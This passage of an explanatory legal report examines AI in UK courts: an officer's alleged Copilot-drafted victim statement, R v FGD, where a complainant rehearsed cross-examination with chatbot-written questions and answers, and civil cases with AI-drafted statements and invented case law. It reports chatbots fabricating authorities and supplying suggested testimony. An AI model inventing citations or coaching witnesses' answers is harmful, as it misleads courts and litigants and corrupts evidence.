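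Press coverage of the Derbyshire allegation also made it unclear what the officer was accused of doing. *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) refers to fake evidence in its headline and manipulated digital content in its text, which suggests doctored photographs or recordings. The force's own phrase, "evidential material", is much broader and would cover both a doctored photograph and a VPS that contained nothing false. The article adds that the concerns were raised internally, which would help to explain how the Gibson officer's prompts came to light if he is the same officer.

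The officer could still be charged with perverting the course of justice even though Gibson's appeal failed. The offence requires an act that tends to pervert the course of justice and an intention to pervert it, but the attempt does not have to succeed, so an officer can be guilty even if the judge was not misled by the statement. A jury would have to decide whether a mostly accurate but manipulative victim personal statement is enough.

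The force said in June that it was working closely with the CPS. Any review of the other cases will be harder than the Gibson appeal. A reviewer can check a statement line by line against a recording, but without one has only the officer's prompts, if they survive, and the witness's memory. The consequences could also be more serious than a few months added to a sentence. A powerful witness statement may persuade a suspect to plead guilty, and a witness may reread it before trial and repeat its phrases to a jury.

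A second Derbyshire inquiry is easily confused with the first. TechSpot reports that the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, is investigating a senior detective who allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The force referred the matter on 23 June after an internal review, and the IOPC began its inquiry in August. The detective has received a notice of alleged gross misconduct, but there is no finding yet. A brief online summary, *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, treats the detective and the officer accused of creating evidence as different people. Even if they are the same person, the allegations differ, because this one concerns a detective's records of his own decisions rather than a witness's account of a crime.

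According to TechSpot, the Derbyshire force approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. An officer could hardly draft a useful VPS under that condition, since a victim's interview is full of personal data. If the Gibson officer worked for Derbyshire and wrote the statement after May 2025, he broke the rule by uploading the transcript, regardless of his prompt about making the judge weep.

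### The pause on police use

In October 2026, about a month after the Gibson judgment, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Thorne (2026), in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, connects this with concerns about commercial AI systems in work where accuracy and provenance (being able to tell where a piece of text came from) are important. The instruction settles the argument about "in this way" for now, because even the well-meaning officer with the transcript has to stop using AI to prepare court statements.

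A pause is temporary, however, and forces that have paid for Copilot will want to use it. If they use it to draft statements again, they could at least keep the recording, the prompts and the first draft, and give them all to the prosecutor. Extending the CPS's disclosure rule for cleaned-up statements to chatbot drafts would give the defence what Gibson's lawyers managed to obtain, though it would not make the drafts good evidence.

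Prosecutors need that information too. Under Perkins, the prosecution is responsible for putting admissible evidence before the sentencing judge, and the Court of Appeal has now told it not to rely on statements like this one. Prosecutors can hardly comply if the officer doesn't mention Copilot. In Gibson, someone who read the VPS beside the interview transcript might have noticed the change of style, but a busy prosecutor has little reason to compare them when the defendant has pleaded guilty.

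The Ministry of Justice responded to the Guardian's findings in more general terms. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson said the government was taking steps to make the use of AI in courts "safe, appropriate, and properly controlled", and pointed to additional judges, legal officers, modern case management systems and remote hearings. None of these measures would have stopped the Gibson statement, which an officer produced before the case reached the sentencing judge.

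An instruction to the police also doesn't affect what victims do for themselves. A woman who finds it hard to write about an attack can ask a chatbot at home for help with her victim personal statement. Perkins requires the decision to make a statement to be hers and the contents to be evidence, but it was decided long before chatbots could supply the words.

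## The complainant who rehearsed with a chatbot

In R v FGD [2026] EWCA Crim 918, a complainant (the alleged victim) used AI to prepare for cross-examination in a rape trial. The trial judge halted the prosecution because he thought the defendant could no longer have a fair trial. On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. Unlike in Gibson, where an officer had used AI to write a statement, the concern was whether what the complainant said in the witness box was still their own evidence.

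### The trial at Lewes Crown Court

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v FGD* (2026) leaves out details that could identify the people involved and calls the complainant "they". The complainant and the defendant had previously had a casual, consensual sexual relationship, which the complainant ended some weeks before the night in question. That night the complainant was under the influence of alcohol and drugs. The prosecution argued that the complainant would not have consented, was incapable of consenting anyway, and that the defendant must have seen this. The defence argued that there was no penetration or, if there was, that the complainant consented.

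The complainant was the only prosecution witness. As is usual in such cases, their evidence in chief was a recorded police interview. In cross-examination, the defence barrister challenged their account of where they had been at a particular time that evening. After court, the complainant apparently went through their cloud storage and took screenshots to show where they had been and when. The next day the prosecutor asked to recall them so that the jury could see the screenshots.

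In response, the defence asked for a full download of the complainant's phone. Recorder Hay (a recorder is a part-time judge) ordered one and adjourned the trial for some days.

The two documents in the download contained a summary of what the complainant remembered of the night, followed by 24 questions in the style of a cross-examination, with suggested answers. The questions were under headings such as "On Consent and Capacity" and "On Your Behaviour After". The introduction was warm in tone, with a suggestion to have someone nearby for support and a promise of a summary showing the complainant "how strong and consistent your account actually is".

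When asked who they had been communicating with, the complainant replied, "I had put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court". The defence did not accept that AI had written the documents, since a real person could have sent them. The appeal judges assumed that AI had written them but did not know what prompts the complainant had used.

The defence barrister applied for a stay for abuse of process, an order that halts a prosecution. A court can grant a stay if a fair trial is impossible or if trying the defendant at all would offend its sense of justice, and he relied on the first ground. The prosecutor argued in writing that the trial could continue. But at the hearing, the recorder went through the questions with him and concluded that this was coaching, "whether or not done by AI or someone else". The prosecutor accepted that there might be only one way forward, "to proceed,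 essentially by not proceeding". The recorder could see no remedy and stayed the case.

Prosecutors can appeal against a ruling that ends a trial, but they must agree to the defendant's acquittal if the appeal fails. They took that risk here, and the recorder's jury did not reach a verdict.

### Coaching and familiarisation

The ban on coaching comes from R v Momodou and Limani, a 2005 appeal that followed a disturbance at the Yarl's Wood immigration detention centre in 2002. The prosecution relied largely on custody officers from Group 4, the company that ran the centre. Group 4's solicitors had arranged training for some of them before the trial. According to an online case summary, *Regina v Momodou and Limani*, these officers practised giving evidence about a fictional scenario designed to reflect some of the real incidents.

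The Court of Appeal held in Momodou that nobody may train a witness for a criminal trial, for either side. Witnesses should give their own evidence, influenced as little as possible by what anyone else has said. Rehearsal may lead an honest witness to shift the emphasis of their account towards a version that seems more accurate or better remembered, and a dishonest witness will quickly work out how to improve theirs. The court thought these dangers existed even when the training was one-to-one with someone unconnected to the case.

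Familiarisation is allowed because ignorance of court procedure doesn't make anyone's evidence more accurate. The court, as quoted in isurv's *R v Momodou*, said witnesses should not be "taken by surprise at the way it works". A witness can learn who will be in the courtroom and what each person does. Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* (2026) explains that they can also take advice on how to give evidence effectively.

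The Independent's *Guidance on witness familiarisation in criminal trials* (2005) reports the strict conditions that Momodou set for familiarisation by outside agencies. A solicitor or barrister should normally supervise it, and nobody involved should have personal knowledge of the events. The organisers must keep a record of who attended and of all the written material, none of which may resemble the issues in the case. If somebody starts to discuss the case, the trainer must stop them, explain why, and warn them about contaminating evidence.

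The documents in FGD would have failed almost all these conditions. They dealt with the night itself, and no lawyer supervised the exercise. The reasons for the ban apply fairly easily to a chatbot, since a witness can absorb a suggested answer from a screen as well as from a person. A witness can also learn from 24 questions sorted by subject which parts of their account matter most and where the defence is likely to attack it.

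Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach* treats FGD as settling that a witness who uses AI to prepare can break the coaching rule. The judgment does say this, but neither side argued otherwise. The prosecution's new barrister, Paul Jarvis KC, did not dispute that the documents amounted to some form of forbidden coaching, so the judges never had to consider where preparation with a chatbot becomes coaching.

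A witness who asked a chatbot only for likely questions would be a much harder case than FGD, where the chatbot suggested answers. Anyone facing cross-examination thinks about what the other side might ask, and no court could forbid that. A chatbot may predict those questions much better than the witness could, but it has not supplied any evidence. However, a good list of questions can show a witness which parts of their story need work, which is one of the dangers described in Momodou.

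The appeal judges' advice is broader than the ban. They said that all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare for giving evidence. Taken literally, this would cover asking a chatbot where the judge sits. Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to prohibited coaching* says more narrowly that witnesses should not use AI to prepare the substance of their evidence. Bond Solon sells witness training, so it benefits if some preparation remains lawful, but its version fits Momodou better. The judges' broader advice may still be safer for a nervous witness preparing alone, because a conversation that begins with courtroom layout can easily move on to the alleged offence. Momodou requires a human trainer to stop the conversation at that point, which an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to do.

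### Whether a jury could still assess the evidence

The defence mainly argued that cross-examination could not separate the complainant's own evidence from what somebody else had suggested. The questions and answers covered the central issues, so if the complainant gave a clear, confident answer about consent, the jury could not tell whether they remembered it that way or had read it in the document, and the complainant might not know either. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) cites an experiment on chatbots amplifying witnesses' false memories. Reed Smith raises a similar difficulty with written statements in civil cases, where a court may be unable to distinguish cosmetic help from substantive influence afterwards.

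Jarvis replied that the recorder had several less drastic options. He could have given the defence time to investigate, with a new jury if necessary. He could have let the jurors read the documents and watch the defence cross-examine the complainant about them, and given them a strong warning. The defence could also have asked him to exclude the complainant's evidence, or to stop the case at the end of the prosecution evidence because too little of it was left.

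The defence answered the last two suggestions well by pointing out that, with only one prosecution witness, excluding that witness's evidence would end the case as surely as a stay would. The real disagreement was therefore about whether the jury could deal with the problem if it knew everything.

The appeal judges thought it could, mainly because of the recorded interview. On the information they had, the complainant gave that interview some years before the trial and long before using AI. There were also text messages to friends from the time. If the interview date was right, all the evidence in chief was uncontaminated, and the jury only had to compare the answers in cross-examination with the coaching documents. The recorder did not appear to have considered this. He also did not say in his reasons which alternatives to a stay he had examined, although the appeal judges understood how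 the prosecutor's apparent concession had misled him.

The police interview is a strong reason for letting the trial continue. If the complainant said in the interview that they couldn't remember getting home, but described the journey in detail at trial, the jury could see the change and ask where it came from. But some of the 24 questions may not have come up in the interview, and for those the jury has no earlier answer to compare.

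Cross-examination also matters more than the judgment suggests, because it is the defendant's main opportunity to test the accusation when a case depends on one person's word. Even if the rehearsal did not affect the complainant's interview, a witness who has practised may stay calm under cross-examination where they would otherwise have hesitated, and jurors may take calmness for honesty.

Jurors must be sure that the defendant is guilty to convict, but they don't have to work out exactly how much a document influenced an answer. If they can't tell whether a crucial answer is a memory or a suggestion, they should disregard it, and acquit if the remaining evidence doesn't make them sure of guilt.

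This depends on jurors doing what judges expect of them. Momodou expresses confidence that they do, and says juries "lean over backwards" to prevent unfairness to a defendant. Nobody can check this in a particular case, but English criminal trials rely on the same assumption whenever a judge tells a jury to ignore something. It would be odd to abandon it only when the problem involves a chatbot.

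The case for continuing the trial was weaker in Momodou than in FGD. Several witnesses had attended training that everyone agreed was improper, but the trial judge refused to halt the prosecution of the two men. He told the jury, "There is no place for witness training in our country". The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions because the jury had heard all about the training. After Momodou, a stay would have been hard to justify in FGD, which had one witness and an early recording.

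### A coach that leaves a record

The appeal judges' second reason for allowing a trial was that everything the AI "coach" provided was "fully recorded" and the jury could see all of it. Human coaching usually happens in private, without a full record, so a court cannot find out exactly what the coach suggested.

A chat log lets a barrister compare a suggested answer with what the witness said in court and ask about every similarity. With a human coach, the barrister might have only the recollections of the coach and the witness, who would both have reason to play down the conversation.

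But the judges had already said that they didn't know what the prompts were. In Gibson, the prompts were the most revealing evidence. The complainant in FGD might have asked what to expect in court or how to make a weak account convincing. A jury would probably view these two requests very differently, even if they produced the same 24 questions.

The record may also have been less complete than the judges assumed. The introduction to the coaching material includes a wish to "check in with you again", mentions "everything you've shared about that night" and calls the night in question "this section". These phrases suggest a longer conversation, probably with other sections. The recorder described the material as an email and notes, so the police may have found copied text rather than the chatbot's own log. Any missing parts could be harmless or could contain earlier drafts of the answers.

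Lawyers can also call a human coach as a witness, and the coach can explain what the complainant said first and which answers the coach suggested. Nobody can usefully cross-examine a chatbot about a conversation from months ago. This hardly matters if the full log survives, but if it doesn't, the court has only the complainant's account of the conversation.

Deletion is therefore the obvious weakness in the argument, because a person can delete a conversation in seconds, perhaps only to keep a partner from reading it. But missing phone evidence doesn't automatically end a prosecution. The CPS's *Court of Appeal ruling on Reasonable Lines of Enquiry* describes R v E, a 2018 case in which a judge stayed proceedings because the police had not seized a complainant's phone. The Court of Appeal reversed the stay and held that a fair trial would have been possible. In Charnock, the conviction stood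 even though a complainant had failed to hand over a phone for examination, according to the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2021).

Those cases suggest that a court would probably let a trial continue after a witness deleted their chats, provided that the jury knew about the deletion. But deleted coaching is worse than an unexamined phone in one respect, because the phone may contain nothing useful, whereas a witness who admits to rehearsing with a chatbot and deleting the conversation has confirmed that relevant material existed. The defendant has to show that a fair trial is impossible but can't point to the harmful suggestions.

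The problem is even worse without an early recording. Suppose a shop worker sees a robbery, talks it through with a chatbot that evening, and gives the police a written statement the next day. There is no account from before the chat to compare with anything they say later. If they also delete the chat, neither of the appeal judges' main reasons for allowing a trial in FGD would apply.

### Excluding the evidence or stopping the trial

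After FGD, courts can still exclude evidence or stay proceedings in worse cases. The judges said that a witness's use of AI could, in an extreme case, create so much unfairness that a court might have to consider excluding evidence. They also repeated that a stay is an exceptional measure of last resort. Under Momodou, a court can order one even when the prosecution is blameless and somebody else caused the unfairness.

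The usual power to exclude prosecution evidence is section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which the FGD judgment doesn't name. It lets a judge refuse evidence on which the prosecution "proposes to rely" if it would make the proceedings so unfair that the judge ought not to admit it. The judge must consider all the circumstances, including how the evidence was obtained.

Section 78 fits FGD rather badly. The prosecution relied mainly on the recorded interview, which came before the coaching. The evidence that may have been contaminated was the complainant's answers to the defence's own questions. To have the interview excluded, the defence would have to argue that it could no longer test the interview fairly. Section 78 also applies only to evidence that the jury has not yet heard. After that, the judge has to rely on older powers, such as telling the jury to disregard the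 evidence or starting again with a new jury. At a retrial, the defence can raise the issue before the complainant gives evidence.

The robbery example is a stronger case for exclusion. If the shop assistant is one of several witnesses and there is good camera footage, a judge could exclude only the assistant's evidence and let the trial continue. If the assistant is the only person who can identify the robber, exclusion will probably end the prosecution. Something similar happened at the Momodou trial, where the judge withdrew the case against one defendant from the jury because the evidence against him came largely from trained witnesses.

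Section 78 applies only to prosecution evidence, so a judge cannot use it against a defendant or defence witness who rehearses with a chatbot. The ban on coaching covers them too, but in practice the prosecutor would cross-examine them and the judge would warn the jury.

A civil judge can reject a coached witness's evidence. Bristows' *Witness coaching 2.0* describes a case from earlier in 2026 in which a man received coaching during cross-examination through smart glasses connected to his phone. The judge rejected his oral evidence and his witness statement. His conduct was more blatant than what happened in FGD because he was getting help with his answers as he gave them.

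### Support for complainants and searches of their phones

Court delays and poor communication may help explain why a complainant would turn to a chatbot. In 2025 the Victims' Commissioner, who represents the interests of crime victims in England and Wales, told MPs that the criminal courts had a record backlog of 78,329 cases at the end of June. Some victims had trial dates in 2029, according to the *Victims Commissioner written submission to the Justice Select Committee* (2025), and many were losing faith as the courts repeatedly moved their trials. Her *Letter for Sir Brian Leveson from Victims Commissioner* (2025) also identified poor communication as a major problem. A chatbot is available at any hour, and the one in FGD seems to have provided reassurance as well as legal preparation.

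Prosecutors must meet witnesses before they give evidence and explain the procedure, under CPS guidance described in Counsel's *Approach CPS guidance 'caution' Bar warned*. In areas that tested the scheme, 89.5 per cent of witnesses were satisfied or fairly satisfied with the support, but the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, warned that the guidance might reduce the chances of conviction. The meeting also takes place at court, by which time a complainant may have been worrying for years.

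More support would help, but it would not fully replace what the chatbot provided. A complainant probably most wants to know what the defence will ask about that night and how to answer, and nobody is allowed to rehearse that with them. The best lawful substitute is probably practice on an invented case, which the Momodou conditions seem to allow if it bears no resemblance to the real one. Such practice could make cross-examination less frightening without affecting the complainant's memory of what happened.

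The complainant in FGD also lost privacy. In R v Bater-James (2020), the Court of Appeal held that investigators should not assume they may inspect a complainant's phone. Deka Chambers' *Tom Little QC in important case setting out the key principles* (2020) reports that they need a "properly identifiable foundation for the inquiry". The Law Gazette's *R v Bater-James and another* (2020) adds that they should review a witness's messages in stages.

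Those limits followed years of complaints about excessive searches. The Office of the Victims' Commissioner's *OVC briefing on the Home Office third party material consultation* (2022) described "a culture of disproportionate intrusion" on rape complainants' privacy. The Office welcomed better legal protection against phone searches that year, but was disappointed that Parliament had not extended it to records held by others. According to *Briefing on TPM privilege and legal representation for rape victims* (2022), the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had called on the criminal justice system to stop collecting excessive personal information from victims of rape and serious sexual assault. A conversation with a chatbot can be as private as one with a counsellor, and a phone search may expose it.

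The appeal judges were uneasy about the order to download the entire phone and asked why it was so wide. They were told there had been concern about the police investigation of phone material, particularly after the complainant produced selected screenshots at the last minute. The judges remained concerned but accepted that the download had produced highly relevant documents.

The original dispute was about where the complainant had been at a particular time, so a narrow search for location data, of the kind Bater-James encourages, would probably have missed the coaching documents. The jury would then have heard the complainant's answers without knowing about the rehearsal. The judges' confidence in a recorded coach is therefore justified only if someone finds the record, and in FGD finding it took a search they thought might be too wide.

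A better approach would be to ask the witness first. If they say they used a chatbot to prepare, the defence has a specific reason to request that conversation, and nobody needs to read the rest of the phone. Some witnesses will lie or forget, but a wrong answer would give the defence grounds for a further search. The police or CPS could also ask before the trial and tell the witness not to delete anything, which would be fairer than letting the chatbot use come out during cross-examination.

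### The retrial and the call for rules

The Court of Appeal wanted the retrial listed as soon as possible because the allegations were already old. The defendant remained on unconditional bail. No outcome appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Any verdict may be hard to recognise, because FGD are random initials and the judgment conceals the details that would link it to a local news story.

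The judges expected similar cases and suggested that the National Police Chiefs' Council, the CPS and the committee that writes the Criminal Procedure Rules consider how to regulate AI in criminal proceedings. The committee met eight days later. Mr Justice Griffiths, one of the three appeal judges, and Jarvis, who had won the appeal, both attended as members. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), record discussions of expert witnesses, audio recording and second-class post, but nothing about witnesses using AI. The agenda may simply have been full already, and the committee had further meetings planned for July and October.

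Civil justice has moved faster. In October the Civil Justice Council recommended that witnesses declare their use of AI in preparing statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). In mid-November Dolan and Hill still thought guidance on AI would be useful across the judiciary.

Criminal witnesses could get a simple warning against preparing with AI long before anyone agrees on detailed rules. FGD recommends that they be "firmly discouraged" from doing so, but doesn't make anyone responsible for telling them. The police officer who records the first interview is probably the best person to warn them, since a warning on the morning of the trial may come years too late.

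## AI-drafted statements in civil courts and tribunals

In civil courts and tribunals, most people who use chatbots to write witness statements are litigants in person. Judges have usually responded by giving the statement less weight, and sometimes by taking no notice at all. In the best-documented cases, judges complained about borrowed wording, argument in place of evidence, and law that was wrong or did not exist. No account of these cases reports a finding that a chatbot made up an event.

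### Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank

Fictitious authorities had appeared in witness statements by the spring of 2025. Hamad Al-Haroun, a Kuwaiti living in the UK, was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million over a financing agreement. In April 2025 Mrs Justice Dias, a High Court judge, gave the bank more time to file its evidence, and Al-Haroun asked the court to reverse her decision. Both sides agreed that this minor procedural request did not need a hearing. Al-Haroun supported it with witness statements from himself and his solicitor.

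A judicial assistant listed 45 citations from the statements and the letters to the court, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the passages attributed to them. One of the fictitious decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias herself.

She referred the papers for possible action against the lawyers. Two senior judges then heard the matter together with Ayinde, a homelessness case in which a barrister had cited fictitious authorities. Their judgment, Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, traces the error in Al-Haroun to the client, who had done the legal research himself using public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and had complete confidence in the results. His solicitor put them into his own statement without checking them. A barrister also saw the documents before they went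 to the court and advised against making the application, but the solicitor's side said he had not pointed out that any of the cases were fake.

The solicitor should have caught his client's mistakes about the law, but he repeated them in his own signed witness statement, which made them look more reliable. The judges found it "extraordinary" that he had relied on his client for legal research. Under the reasoning in Wetherspoon, legal argument had little place in either witness statement, even if every case cited had been real.

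The judges accepted that neither man had meant to mislead anyone. They pointed out that attributing a fake decision to the judge who would read it could never have worked as a deliberate deception. They referred the solicitor and his firm to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, and took no action against Al-Haroun.

His claim failed later that month because he had sued too late and because the losses belonged to companies rather than to him personally, as Foxton (2025) explains in *Hamad Al Haroun v Qatar National Bank QPSC & Anor*. The fictitious cases were not the reason. The judge accepted that parts of his story were arguable, including his allegation that somebody had forged his signature on a cheque. A court can therefore take a witness's account of events seriously even when the statement contains a lot of invented law.

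### Godwin v Godwin

The most detailed English criticism of an AI-assisted witness statement in 2026 came in Godwin v Godwin, which Judge Klein decided in the High Court in Leeds in April. The parties, neither of whom had a lawyer, disagreed about what should happen to a dead person's body. A district judge had ordered them to follow Practice Direction 57AC, the strict rules for business trials, and to sign its certificate of compliance. She had also warned that the court might exclude a statement that broke the rules, or give it less weight.

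The defendant and his former wife, who gave evidence for him, wrote in their statements that they had received limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation from a "digital assistant", which was ChatGPT. They claimed that they had each written and uploaded a first draft, and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* gives the judge's reasons for doubting this. He had not received the first drafts, so he could not check. He also thought "digital assistant" was an odd term for an AI tool in ordinary English, and the defendant could not satisfactorily explain why he had chosen it. ChatGPT might have supplied the phrase, or the defendant might have been trying to obscure what he had used. The judge could not be sure that either statement was in the witness's own words, so he treated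 both witnesses' evidence with caution.

The judge did not find that ChatGPT had changed the facts, or even that it had definitely changed the wording. He had other reasons to be wary of the defendant's evidence, so it is hard to tell how much the use of ChatGPT harmed the defendant's case.

The judge also said that neither witness had a good reason to use ChatGPT, because both were sophisticated people who could have used a word processor's spelling and grammar checker. This argument is slightly strange, because the chance that ChatGPT altered a sentence doesn't depend on whether the writer needed help, and a confident writer is more likely to notice a change than somebody who struggles with English. The point makes more sense as a comment on credibility, since people who already had a spellchecker may have wanted more from ChatGPT than correct spelling.

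The case is also uncomfortable because the two witnesses had volunteered that they used some kind of tool, and a witness who kept quiet might have escaped criticism. But the two could have avoided most of the trouble by naming ChatGPT and attaching their first drafts.

### Employment and industrial tribunals

Employment tribunals hear claims about matters such as dismissal and discrimination. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* cites 2023 government figures showing that one case in three involved a litigant in person (someone without a lawyer). Legal aid is not available in these tribunals, and the firm believes that chatbots are encouraging more people to bring claims.

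Two decisions from Northern Ireland's industrial tribunals, its equivalent of employment tribunals, came within weeks of each other and had different outcomes. In Hegarty v NI Fire & Rescue Service, a man representing himself claimed disability discrimination. At an earlier hearing, a judge had told him that his witness statement should contain only evidence. According to Irish Legal News' *Northern Ireland employment judge in AI warning*, he admitted using AI to help prepare the statement, which contained few facts and a lot of argument. During cross-examination, he had to add evidence that should have been in the statement.

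The claimant said he had used AI only to analyse the legal points. The earlier judge had mentioned a real case, Dornan v Chief Constable, to warn him about a difficulty with his claim. He couldn't find the decision and relied on AI, which produced the wrong answer that the case supported his claim. Employment Judge Sheils called the use of AI in sworn evidence a "very disturbing development".

The tribunal dismissed the claim because the claimant had brought it too late. Tughans' *AI in employment disputes* notes that the tribunal also found his evidence unreliable throughout, so it didn't need to decide how much the use of AI had reduced the statement's weight.

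In the other case, Humphrey v Martin, the owner of a skin clinic was defending a claim without a lawyer. She admitted in cross-examination that she had used AI to help with "setting out" her evidence. The claimant's barrister argued that the tribunal should give it less weight because the words were not hers. The tribunal disagreed, because she had adopted the statement as her evidence and nobody had identified a passage that was wrong or came from somewhere else.

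The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the clinic owner's statement did what a witness statement should, while Mr Hegarty's would have been a bad one even if he had written every word himself. But Humphrey is much more forgiving than Godwin. In Godwin, Judge Klein gave the evidence less weight because he couldn't be sure whose words he was reading, whereas the Northern Irish tribunal in Humphrey expected the other side to identify a specific problem.

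An employment tribunal in Great Britain was more precise in Warrener-Iglesias v Coretech Security Services, assessing different parts of the claimant's statement separately. The passages that most obviously came from ChatGPT were mainly platitudes and bare assertions. The judge thought these would have been unpersuasive anyway, and gave them even less weight because they were not the claimant's words. The passages about his life, influences and activities appeared to be his own material in more formal language, and the judge did not hold the use of ChatGPT against him there.

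This is probably the best of the three approaches, since a chatbot can ruin one paragraph of a statement and leave the next intact. The judge recognised that ChatGPT might have prompted the claimant to include things he would otherwise have left out, because it "knows what boxes need to be ticked". He was perhaps a little generous in comparing this to a solicitor taking instructions, because the interview rules that stop solicitors from suggesting answers don't apply to a chatbot.

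A tribunal can also test an AI-written statement by hearing more from the witness. Mondaq's *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement invalidate* describes a claimant whose first language was Greek and who had relied on AI to write her statement. The tribunal recalled her to give evidence in Greek through a translator, and was satisfied that this and the other side's questions had tested her account adequately. It took the use of AI into account when weighing the evidence but did not reject what she said. The article concluded that tribunals had little interest in how witnesses put their facts into writing, which seems too optimistic after Hegarty.

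In immigration, the reported problem is instead fabricated case law. EIN (2026), an immigration law information service, describes two applications to the Upper Tribunal in which representatives submitted grounds and supporting material citing nonexistent cases generated by AI. Neither application shows that AI invented an applicant's account of what had happened to them.

### Help for people without lawyers

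The argument for allowing AI is strongest for people who would otherwise have no help. Doughty Street Chambers' article on Godwin sets out the case that chatbots can help people with learning difficulties or limited education to explain themselves, which may also help the court. Word processors already correct spelling and suggest phrases, and people who can afford a solicitor get far more help. A rule that bans chatbots but allows solicitors to draft statements would mainly affect people who can't afford a solicitor.

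In D (a child), a Court of Appeal case, a mother without a lawyer had used AI to prepare a long legal argument that cited some cases that did not exist and others that were irrelevant. Lord Justice Baker found it "entirely understandable" that people in her position turn to AI, according to Kingsley Napley's *AI in the Courtroom* (2026), and accepted that she had not meant to mislead. But he held that litigants in person, like lawyers, owe the court a duty to make sure the cases they cite are genuine and support their argument.

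Judges more often complain that AI drafting doesn't help the litigants who use it. In an employment case about a worker who had reported mouldy cheese, the claimant had apparently used ChatGPT to write her statement and submissions, then added her own details. The documents were wordy but broadly relevant, while what she said aloud was vague. The Law Gazette reported that the judge had a strong feeling she was pursuing "a claim she does not understand".

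AI drafting can make even a good case harder to follow. A claimant known as CX, who had won £53,782.86 from the Ministry of Justice for discrimination and harassment, asked the tribunal to reconsider the award. The Law Gazette reported that the judge refused and said the apparently AI-generated documents would have been easier to understand in the claimant's own words. In Whelan v Gensight, another tribunal made a similar comment to a claimant.

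The extra pages also delay other people's cases, since another hearing has to wait if a judge spends an afternoon looking for four relevant facts in 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny, the Law Society's president thinks the extra pages are undermining efforts to clear the court backlog.

People can still use a chatbot to organise their thoughts, but they have good reason to ask it only for a timeline or a list of points they have forgotten to cover, and then write the statement themselves. The Civil Justice Council's working group has said that litigants in person urgently need guidance on using AI, and advice of this kind would be a sensible start.

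### What litigants and lawyers can check

Some litigants in person don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, or how to check whether it has. In Harber v HMRC, a 2023 tax appeal, a woman relied on nine fabricated tribunal decisions that a "friend in a solicitor's office" had given her. When the tribunal raised the problem, she couldn't see that it mattered, because she thought there must be other cases like them. She had not heard of the free websites that publish real judgments.

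A tax tribunal later suggested precautions such as asking the chatbot to cite specific paragraphs and telling it not to answer if it was unsure. Sharp doubted that the second precaution materially reduces the risk. In her court's view, the important safeguard is to check the output against an authoritative source.

That advice works for law, but the authoritative source for the facts in a witness statement is usually the witness. A woman who was at a meeting can tell, by reading the draft slowly, that ChatGPT has added a remark her manager never made. It would therefore be reasonable for courts to forgive litigants in person more readily for a fictitious case than for a fictitious event, because they are badly placed to check case law but better placed than anyone to check their own account.

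Lawyers have much less excuse. They must check AI research against reliable sources before using it, even when somebody else did the research. The Ayinde judgment compares this duty to a lawyer's responsibility when relying on a trainee's work.

In Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar, a small claim about the return of some goods, a solicitor missed obvious signs that appeal papers had not been checked. They contained wrong citations, irrelevant cases and notes that a chatbot or research tool seemed to have addressed to the lawyer, such as "Relevance: your client was a litigant in person". *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (Grimshaw, 2026) records that the solicitor had signed a statement of truth on the grounds of appeal. He explained that a paralegal had prepared the research and that he had not verified it. Judge Grimshaw accepted that he was genuinely sorry but considered the signature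 an aggravating feature. The case involved legal documents rather than AI-written witness evidence.

Courts have begun to require people to confirm that their legal citations are accurate, as well as their facts. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that the Upper Tribunal's immigration forms now require a legal representative to confirm, with a statement of truth, that each case cited exists and supports the point. Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom* reports that in Elden v HMRC, a 2026 tax case, the tribunal ordered a party to attach the full judgments and confirm that every statement of fact, case summary and reference had been checked. Signing such a confirmation doesn't ensure that someone has checked carefully, but it makes it harder for them to blame a paralegal for errors.

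### What a court can do

The simplest response is to give the statement less weight. The judge can do this in the ordinary judgment, without a separate hearing, and can discount one paragraph while accepting another. This also suits a litigant in person, who may have no other evidence. However, the parties may never learn whether the statement would have succeeded in the witness's own words.

A judge can go further and strike out all or part of a document. In Bandla v SRA, a former solicitor cited 25 nonexistent cases in an appeal against losing his right to practise. He denied using AI and insisted that his points were sound anyway. The judge struck out his grounds of appeal as an abuse of the court's process. The accounts of the witness statement cases above don't report any sanction this severe. Striking out a litigant's only statement could decide the case, which would be a harsh penalty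 for padding and poor writing.

A court can also make a wasted costs order, which requires a lawyer to pay personally for the expense they have caused. It must find that the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, that this caused unnecessary costs, and that an order would be just. The court made such an order in Ayinde.

Lawyers who cite fictitious cases are now usually referred to their regulator. In Ayinde, the court warned that public criticism alone will rarely be enough. In Rodney, the judge referred both the solicitor and the director of his firm to the SRA, even though they had taken an Open University course on generative AI four days before the hearing.

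A disciplinary tribunal can strike off a lawyer without finding dishonesty. The foreign lawyer's case in Lee's tracker is SRA v Kumar, decided in August 2026, which was the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. The SRA had not alleged that Kumar was dishonest. He also had a criminal conviction, but Lee reports that the tribunal would have struck him off for the AI allegation alone.

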